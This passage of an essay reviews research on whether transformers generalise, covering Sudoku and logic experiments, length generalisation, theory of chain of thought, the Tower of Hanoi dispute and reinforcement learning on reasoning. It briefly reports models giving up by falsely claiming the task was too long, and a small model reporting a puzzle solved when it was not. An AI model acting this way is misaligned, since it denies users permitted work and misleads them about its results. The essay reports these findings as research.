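The parts did help in experiments with Sudoku, where the model wrote out every step. *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers* (Nam, Abdool and colleagues, 2022) used 6×6 grids and a technique called the Hidden Single, which places a digit in a cell when no other empty cell in the same row, column or box can hold it. Given a cell and a digit, the model wrote whether each of the other five cells could contain the digit, and then gave its verdict.

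Even on ordinary held-out puzzles, models that wrote these intermediate steps solved 99.9%, compared with 87.8% for models that answered immediately.

The researchers then restricted the training data. Some models practised the Hidden Single in only four of the six rows, while others never practised it on a column. Models trained only on this did little better than chance on the rows or columns they hadn't practised on. Other models also trained on two simpler tasks, checking whether cells were full and whether a cell could contain a digit, with examples covering every row, column and digit. These models applied the Hidden Single well to the unpractised rows, and nearly as well to columns.

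The models still generally failed on digits that had been missing from the Hidden Single puzzles, because they had learned to read each digit only at particular positions. The digit came near the start of the prompt in one of the simpler tasks but later in the Hidden Single prompt. Adding blank tokens and extra lines to align the prompts raised accuracy on the missing digits from about 50% to 94.4%. Using a different position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where each token is, raised it to 95.5% without the blank tokens.

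In *Continual Learning and Out of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task* (2023), Abdool, Nam and McClelland made the problem harder. The model learned the simpler tasks first and didn't practise them again while it learned the Hidden Single. In the hardest test, it trained on Hidden Single puzzles that used only two of the six target digits and were never about a row. None of the ten runs of the basic model reached 90% on the cases left out of training.

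All ten runs passed 90% after Abdool and colleagues enlarged the model, processed the grid separately from the text, and represented each digit the same way in both. They also discouraged changes to weights that were important for the simpler tasks. In many experiments, a model became good at the cases missing from its training set, then got worse at them as it continued to train on that set. The researchers acknowledge that some of their changes seem tailored to Sudoku.

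Even the successful model needed about 20,000 Hidden Single examples to reach 90%, while people who learned the technique typically needed fewer than ten. Those people also had no trouble with digits missing from their tutorial. The model had already practised the component tasks on every digit and row, so this is good evidence that it learned less efficiently. But the tutorial included explanations, which the model couldn't use. The comparison also excludes people who didn't learn the technique, and Nam and colleagues attribute this kind of transfer only to "some human participants".

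### Symbols that never appear in training

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested symbols that the model had never seen, whereas the model in the Sudoku experiments had seen every digit somewhere. The researchers trained small transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The models wrote out each fact that followed from the rules until they could answer. The researchers kept 100 tokens out of training and later used them as names in the problems.

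The standard transformer did well with familiar names but failed when even one name was new. When working through these problems, it ignored the new name or replaced it with a familiar one. People who understand this kind of problem can replace a name such as A with any symbol, so the result looks like a clear failure to learn the rule.

The researchers traced this failure to the way training treats tokens that never appear. Absent tokens are never the correct next token, so training keeps lowering the probability of all of them in the same way. Weight decay, a common training technique, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Together, these effects make the vectors that represent the absent tokens almost identical, so the model has trouble telling one new name from another.

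Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies. They gave the model an extra attention mechanism for copying tokens from its input, and they increased the number of names in the training problems from 150 to as many as 9,600. With both changes, the model could handle one new name, but it still failed when all the names were new. Keeping every token's vector at its random starting value solved that problem, because the vectors stayed distinct. Resetting the vectors every 100 training steps also worked, as long as the training problems had enough different names or the model had the copying mechanism.

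The models could therefore learn the logical procedure in a way that worked with new symbols. Much of the original failure came from how they represented and wrote those symbols. The remedies have a drawback, since general language models usually benefit from adjusting their token vectors during training.

### Longer problems

Length generalisation means solving problems longer than any in training, as Krishnan wanted his model to do with rows of 64 cells. Transformers can do this on some tasks but fail on others that look equally simple. Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They defined a small programming language, RASP-L, whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can easily learn and perform on inputs of any length. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short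 RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data vary enough to rule out shortcuts that work only on short inputs.

Transformers generalised well when copying lists without repeated tokens and badly when the lists had repeats. If every token is different, a model can look in the original list for the token it has just written and then write the one that follows it, which works for a list of any length. In the list A B A C, however, A is followed by B in one place and C in another, so the model must also keep track of where it is.

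The conjecture also explains why the format of the answer matters when transformers add numbers. The first digit of 4999 + 1 depends on a carry from the far right, so a model that writes from left to right must work out the carry before it writes anything. If it writes the answer backwards, each digit depends only on two digits and the carry from the previous step. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers could add longer numbers than they had trained on when the answer was backwards and digits in the same place in each number had the same label.

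Krishnan's automata fit this account. To compute the fortieth cell of the new row, the model must locate the fortieth cell of the old one among dozens of identical zeros and ones. This is much like copying a list with repeats, so his model could have learned Rule 110 and still failed to locate the right cells in a longer row. The conjecture is a useful guide, but it is unproven and doesn't specify exactly how short the program must be.

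Writing out its working can help a model solve longer problems, but the model may also learn how much working to write. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, using a task that asks whether two points in a network are connected. The model moved from point to point, writing down each one it reached. It trained on problems that took six steps and learned to solve them perfectly, but it failed on problems that took twelve, even though the networks had the same number of points and every step worked the same way.

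Their solution was an "inductive scratchpad". When the model writes a new step, it can see only the question and the step before. The software hides everything earlier and renumbers the positions. If Q is the question and s[k] is the state after k steps, the model learns a single function g:

s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1])

The twelfth step then looks like the second, and the model could solve the longer problems. The same approach helped with addition and parity, the task of determining whether a row of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The largest gain on addition required a less natural input format with random tokens, and the model shifted the two numbers as it worked through their digits.

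Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, built the repeated step into the network. Their problems define variables in terms of one another, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, if x₅₅ is the product of x₈₈ and x₁₁₅, which are 6 and 14, the product is 84 and x₅₅ is 15. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got every variable right.

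An ordinary transformer with a chain of thought was nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on, but soon got worse on larger ones. Its accuracy fell by more than the extra steps alone would explain, so it must have become less reliable at the individual steps. A model that solves 97% of problems with 32 variables should still solve about 89% of problems with 128 if it stays equally reliable on each variable.

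The researchers' own model passes the problem through the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for deeper problems. They trained it to compute one more level of variables correctly with each pass. Between passes, the model converts its internal state into definite symbols so that small inaccuracies don't build up. The researchers also deliberately introduced errors to teach the model to repair them. This training raises c, the chance of recovery in Dziri and colleagues' formula.

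| Study | Task and method | Largest size in training | Success up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | Addition, random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Abbe and colleagues | Addition, shifted numbers | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Abbe and colleagues | Parity, random spaces between bits | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Arithmetic with variables, chain of thought | 32 variables | about 40 variables |
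| Altabaa and colleagues | Arithmetic with variables, repeated layers and error correction | 32 variables | 128 variables, the largest size tested |

These results show that networks built from transformer layers can produce solutions of lengths that were absent from their training. They don't show that such networks will discover the right procedure unaided, because the developers, in Chollet's terms, supplied part of the solution. Abbe and colleagues decided what each state should contain, and Altabaa and colleagues specified which values their network should have computed after each pass.

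### From small models to large ones

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues drew conclusions about commercial language models from a similar experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained a small transformer to change short strings of letters by shifting each letter along the alphabet or rearranging the letters. The training examples included the intermediate steps. The model was always correct on familiar combinations of operations, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on unfamiliar ones. It also failed when the strings were longer or shorter than those in training. Sometimes it wrote reasonable-looking steps and then gave a wrong answer.

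Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. They showed convincingly that a model can learn to imitate reasoning without learning a general method, but their evidence is much weaker for large language models. Their model had seen only a few operations on strings of letters, so its training did little to favor learning the operations as separate parts that it could recombine. Lake and Baroni's network was also small, but it learned from thousands of changing languages and could make new combinations. A large language model's pretraining data is far more varied than the data used in either study.

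Thomm and colleagues also gave PEN to commercial models, which allows a more direct comparison. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro solved none of the problems, even when the prompt included a description of the task and eight worked examples. o1-preview solved 70% when the prompt described the procedure and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it couldn't work out the task from examples alone. The small LLaMA model had needed about a million examples to learn the same task, but that number was a poor guide to what a large reasoning model could do from instructions.

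The trouble with unseen tokens also seems to shrink as models get larger. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar these tokens' vectors were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the model with 1 billion weights and 0.24 in the one with 27 billion. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as names, but under 500 with ordinary adjectives or letters. Users rarely encounter this problem, because a made-up name is normally split into familiar tokens.

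Small models are more useful for explaining why models fail. They show that a model can learn much of a rule and still fail on a new case because of a digit's position or the order in which it writes the answer. Nam and colleagues suggest that large models may solve new complex problems because their training text covers the simpler parts more completely. Testing this would require access to that text.

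The researchers in the successful experiments also had the advantage of already knowing the rule, so they could choose component tasks, arrange the digits or decide which steps the model should write. Someone who explains a new game to a chatbot usually does none of this, so the model has to find a useful approach on its own.

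## Whether the architecture causes the failures

Most of the remedies that worked on small transformers changed the training examples or the input format without changing the basic architecture. This counts somewhat against the critics' fifth premise, that the failures come from the architecture or the training method and that scale will not help. But a transformer that succeeds on short problems could still hit a limit on longer ones, and Krishnan described such a limit.

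### Krishnan's explanation

In his 2024 essay, Krishnan contrasted the single forward pass that produces each token with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which stores intermediate results on a tape.

He used "goal drift" to mean that a model loses track of what matters as a task gets longer. He thought attention was too imprecise to reliably pick out the relevant parts of a growing text. When he gave models their earlier answers to a word grid, they often started the whole grid again instead of correcting one cell.

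Krishnan also thought the models couldn't undo their errors. Claude Opus could work through several generations of a cellular automaton but sometimes got one slightly wrong. A person might stop halfway because something looked wrong, but he believed a model could find such an error only by rerunning the whole process.

His explanation combines three claims that need different evidence: that transformers can't compute the answers, that they could but training doesn't teach them how, and that they have learned how but make too many mistakes. Only a proof about the architecture could establish the first claim, while mistakes should become rarer as models improve.

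### What one forward pass can compute

Most of the calculation in a forward pass happens in parallel, because each layer works on every position in the text at once. Only a calculation that depends on an earlier result has to wait for a later layer.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the prompt lists a series of swaps, such as "swap cups 1 and 4". The model must work out where every cup ends up. It could follow the swaps one at a time, or combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Pairing takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, but a long enough list still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

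Theorists express this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length. The circuit's gates can check whether most of their inputs are on, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of digits the network keeps for each value grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it.

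This bound still permits adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, which are all in TC⁰. Comparing every word on a list with the feedback in Wordle is also easy to do in parallel, because no comparison depends on another. The same is true of updating the cells in one step of the Game of Life. A better example for Krishnan would be predicting a cellular automaton many generations ahead in one pass, since each generation depends on the one before. Even then, the theorem describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it can't show that a model will fail on five-letter words or an 8×8 grid.

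Models also do much less in one pass than the theorem allows. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which should be plenty for ten rounds of combining swaps. But when *Think Fast* (2026) tested models from that year on chains of lookups, without letting them write any reasoning, the best models could reliably follow only five or six lookups. Each lookup depended on the result of the one before, and combining them in pairs would shorten this task too. These models are therefore probably limited by what they learned in training rather than by the theorem.

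### What written steps add

A chain of thought gets around the limit set by the fixed number of layers, because the number of serial steps grows with the length of the text. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap, so the next pass has to work out only one more swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. For an input of n tokens, a model gains little from writing only about log n more. With about n written tokens, it can solve the cup problem and any other that requires only reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory. If the number of written tokens can grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of n.

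These proofs make assumptions that no real model fully meets. Merrill and Sabharwal's result still needs precision that grows slowly with the input. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives the usual conditions for an error-free transformer as arbitrary precision and unlimited output tokens. Commercial models store numbers in a fixed number of bits and can process only a limited amount of text. But a laptop also has finite memory and can run algorithms, so these limits alone don't show that a language model can't.

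The written text therefore serves much the same purpose as the tape in Krishnan's comparison. A model can't erase what it has written, but it can write a correction and continue from there. Krishnan accepted that chain of thought partly solves the problem. His remaining objection, that models revisit their answers only if the training data shows them how, is about how models learn.

The proofs don't settle that claim, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. For example, Krishnan failed to teach a transformer the Game of Life, but Radcliffe later succeeded, which shows that the architecture was capable of it. Egg Syntax also distinguished between suitable weights existing and training finding them in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, and concluded only that general reasoning in language models can't be ruled out.

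### How small errors add up

A model that has learned a procedure may still make mistakes when carrying it out. If it gets each step, such as a column in base-9 addition, right with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

The Tower of Hanoi is a common test of this. The player must move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right has a 0.999¹⁰²³ chance of a perfect run, or about 36%.

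| Accuracy per move | 7 discs (127 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | 12 discs (4,095 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A model could therefore know the method perfectly and still fail on large puzzles. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken have used this argument to explain why models do badly on long tasks. In an example that Egg Syntax attributes to them, a model that fails 5% of the time at each step will fail a 15-step task more often than not. If they are right, models don't need a new architecture, because small gains in accuracy per step greatly improve the result.

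Correcting errors makes a large difference here, as it did in Dziri and colleagues' formula. If a model makes an error on one move in 1,000 but corrects nine out of ten errors before continuing, only one move in 10,000 stays wrong. Its chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle rises from 36% to 90%.

Models don't always correct their mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle by Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning. At move 23, it placed disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. It made another 40 moves and then reported that all the discs were on the right peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. Krishnan had this kind of failure in mind. But by November 2025 he accepted that reasoning lets a model start with a wrong pattern and then correct itself, although he thought the problem with the Game of Life remained.

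The formula pⁿ also assumes that slips are independent, and Raju and Netrapalli found that it fits real models poorly. They suggest that attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these inaccuracies build up over a long text. The model writes a wrong token only once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise r and the number of ways q in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it becomes:

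accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If a model solves half the problems of length 100, the formula predicts that it will solve 94% of those half as long and 16% of those twice as long. If its slips were independent, the figures would be 71% and 25%. Accuracy falls more steeply under the formula, so noise that builds up gradually can look like a sudden collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in nearly every case. The main exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified one method, the formula fitted again.

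A good fit doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, since other kinds of error could produce a similar curve. The researchers' multiplication experiment is more direct evidence. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that every digit had its own label, such as x³ for the thousands digit. This should make the right digit easier for attention to find, and it raised Flash's accuracy above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

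These results support part of Krishnan's account of goal drift, because imprecise attention seems to cause errors on long tasks. But the size of the problem varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was markedly more accurate than the other two models, and changing the prompt alone reduced the errors.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many critics took as proof that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and a version of blocksworld. The third was Checker Jumping, in which the player swaps two groups of checkers on a single row. The fourth was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent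 unless their own agent is there too.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning on puzzles of different sizes, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero.

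In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight discs. It collapsed much earlier in Checker Jumping, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing, at three pairs (11 moves). Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, and the researchers concluded that the models had trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

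In Communications of the ACM, Marcus welcomed the results as support for an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks break down outside their training distribution. He found it embarrassing that the models couldn't reliably solve a puzzle that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved by computer in 1957 and whose solution is widely available online. He thought the chances of such models reaching AGI were "truly remote".

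The two parts of this argument are hard to reconcile. If its solution is all over the web, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor example of a problem outside the training distribution, except in the length of the answer. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing may have been harder because the web has fewer examples of it, but they had no access to the training data.

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's clearest point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, yet the test counted every failure on these puzzles against the models.

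Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the answers were too long. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not the 8,191 of a 13-disc one. Lawsen conceded that most models had failed well before this limit, and suggested that they misjudged how much room they had.

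In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten discs. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply running out of space for their output.

They also reran DeepSeek R1 without the usual random choice of tokens, and it still collapsed. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but not a gradual build-up of errors, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

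Later studies supported parts of both sides' arguments. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each answer short. It still struggled at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without making progress. The length of a single answer therefore can't fully explain the failures, though mistakes would still add up over many short answers.

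On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The longer puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, while the shorter ones leave far fewer safe moves. The number of steps therefore doesn't fully explain collapse on larger puzzles.

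Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models gave up. They tested six models on puzzles with up to 12 discs, all small enough to fit within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then sorted the failures by whether the model stopped and claimed the task was too long, or tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Gave up | Tried and failed |
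|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models that gave up most often were the ones Shojaee and colleagues had studied most closely. This supports Lawsen's suspicion about those models, but the other four mostly made real mistakes. A model that gave up might also have failed if it had kept going. Fine-tuning on successful solutions without such claims reduced the tendency to give up by more than half, so at least some of it came from training.

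The experiment with the supplied algorithm can also be interpreted in more than one way. For Checker Jumping, the prompt described a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model following it would still have to find the solution, and might need many more steps than the solution contains. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gave the solution without a search, but it required the model to keep track of many unfinished subtasks at once.

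Raju and Netrapalli gave the model a simpler procedure for the Tower of Hanoi. It had to write the number of each move in binary and find the rightmost 1, whose position showed which disc to move. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so the second disc moves. They also gave the discs random labels so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

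They blamed an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning, since the recipe left almost nothing to reason about. Shojaee and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar result. The disagreement is partly about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure without mistakes. If it does, these models reasoned unreliably on long problems, which is a weaker claim than that they couldn't reason.

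Newer models can also solve harder puzzles before they collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at increasing levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the harder kinds, while GPT-5 Pro managed the fifth or sixth level on most. GPT-5 Pro eventually failed too, so scale and better training had delayed the collapse but not prevented it.

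Many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Marcus acknowledged this, but argued that they fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't limit a model with gigabytes of it. The comparison is misleading because most of those gigabytes hold the model's weights. The model must work out the current position of the discs from the text, while a person with a real puzzle can just look at them.

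Marcus's other answer was that AGI should be as reliable as a computer, even where people are not. That is a reasonable demand for a system that people will depend on, but it is no longer a comparison with people, which the critics' argument depends on. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the team was concerned about the models' illogical process, not that models have limits while people don't. But the team tested no people, so the study can't show whether a person writing out 255 moves without touching the discs would do any better.

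### Writing a program instead

A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Krishnan had accepted this route in 2024, even for the Game of Life, but Marcus described code as an unreliable way for models to make up for their weaknesses. Yet he also said his ideal AGI would combine human adaptability with the computing power and reliability of machines, and a model that writes and runs its own programs is at least an attempt at that.

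Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow programs because they wanted to test reasoning, not just whether the answers were correct. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly. They also noted that the training data probably included programs for these puzzles. This is a strong objection to Lawsen's test, because a model could write the Tower of Hanoi program from memory.

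The objection is weaker when the model has to work out the procedure itself, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did when they wrote their Python generators for Brainfuck. The computer carried out steps that the models had devised. When a person works out a method and writes a program to apply it, we normally credit the person with solving the problem.

The credit a model deserves also depends on who designed the rest of the system. Egg Syntax cited work by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who got very good results on ARC puzzles in 2024 by combining GPT-4o with a Python interpreter. The model wrote the programs, but a person designed the system that used them. A fairer test of the model alone would give it an interpreter and a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, and let it decide whether to write a program.

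## What reinforcement learning on reasoning changes

A critic can accept that transformers can carry out long procedures and still blame the way developers train them for their failures. Krishnan made this objection in April 2024, when language models learned mainly by imitating text. Reasoning models also practise on problems and learn from their own results, so their performance is direct evidence about the training half of the critics' fifth premise.

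### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers usually start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and some first fine-tune it on long chains of thought. They then collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programming tasks with a set of tests. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One round works like this:

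1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
2. A program finds the final answer and compares it with the correct one. In the standard version, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Nobody marks the reasoning.
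3. A training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

GRPO, which several of the Wordle projects used, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, the attempt counts in the adjustment with weight:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected.

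If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time (0.99⁸). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning.

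### Two readings of the gains

Reasoning models did much better than their predecessors at Wordle and disguised blocksworld. These gains could come from transfer, meaning that the models learned general methods, such as checking a result or trying another approach, that also work on problems unlike the ones they practised. Another possible explanation is coverage. Developers may have given the models practice on many more kinds of problem, so fewer tests now fall outside the training distribution.

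If the transfer reading is right, practice on one kind of problem should help with harder, recombined and unfamiliar ones, whereas the coverage reading implies that the gains should shrink quickly as problems become less like those practised. Both readings could be partly true. The leading companies don't disclose which problems their models practise on, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

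### What the base model could already do

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether base models could already solve the problems that this training seems to teach them to solve. The study was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to their presentation there.

They used a measure called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one problem:

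pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁶) of failing 256 tries in a row. Its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is about 92%, compared with 1% on an ordinary test with one try. With a 0.1% chance per try, its pass@256 would be 23%.

Reinforcement learning can raise the share of problems a model solves in one try but lower the share it solves at least once in many tries. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given try, and after training it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its score with one try rises from 1% to 60%, while its score with 256 tries falls from 92% to 60%.

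Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in nearly every comparison, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which was trained on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The researchers tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

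| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 try | Practice problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 training steps, single-try accuracy rose almost as much on the new problems as on the practice problems, which is consistent with transfer. Some of this gain may have come from learning the answer format, because the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on the new ones, which looks much more like coverage than transfer.

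Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 questions in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, a base model given many attempts solved 23. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that current training adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and only makes the existing ones easier to draw out.

This conclusion is also awkward for the critics. If it is right, a small model that had mostly learned to predict text could already solve about two thirds of these competition problems, though only some of the time.

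The argument assumes that the base models' correct answers weren't lucky guesses. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems. It also did so for five of six competition questions, after the researchers excluded those a model could easily guess.

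One solution that the paper presents as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of a set of things, given how many own each one and how many own exactly two or exactly three. The base model first got a negative number, rejected it as impossible and started again. On its third try it used a sound formula and reached the right answer, 73, but made two addition errors that cancelled out. It added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905.

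*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) bases a different measure on this objection, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, trained models kept their advantage over base models however many attempts both had. But Yue and colleagues also found their pattern in programming, where lucky answers can't easily explain it because a program has to pass every test.

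They also tried distillation, fine-tuning a model on chains of thought written by a stronger one. This raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights at every number of attempts they tested. A transformer of that size could therefore learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it, so the limit in these experiments came from what the model happened to try during practice, not from its architecture.

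### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues took the opposite view in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, with extra measures to keep it exploring. They argued that base models catch up with trained ones only in subjects the base models already know well, and that training can add a good deal in other subjects.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gave ProRL's models a larger test, often with thousands of attempts per question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL, which makes their lukewarm verdict more convincing. Of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the starting model didn't, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because a model that very rarely solves a question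 may or may not solve it in a given test, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

On hard puzzles about colouring the points of a network, ProRL raised accuracy with one try from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 tries, the original and trained models both solved every puzzle. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL raised accuracy with one try from 4% to 28%, but lowered accuracy with 1,024 tries from 40% to 30%.

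ProRL's advantage did last on a few tasks, including a one-dimensional version of the ARC puzzles. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which somewhat supports the claim that training adds more where the starting model is weak. The starting model was an unusual "base" because its developers had already distilled it from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so it may have had less left to gain than a model trained only to predict text.

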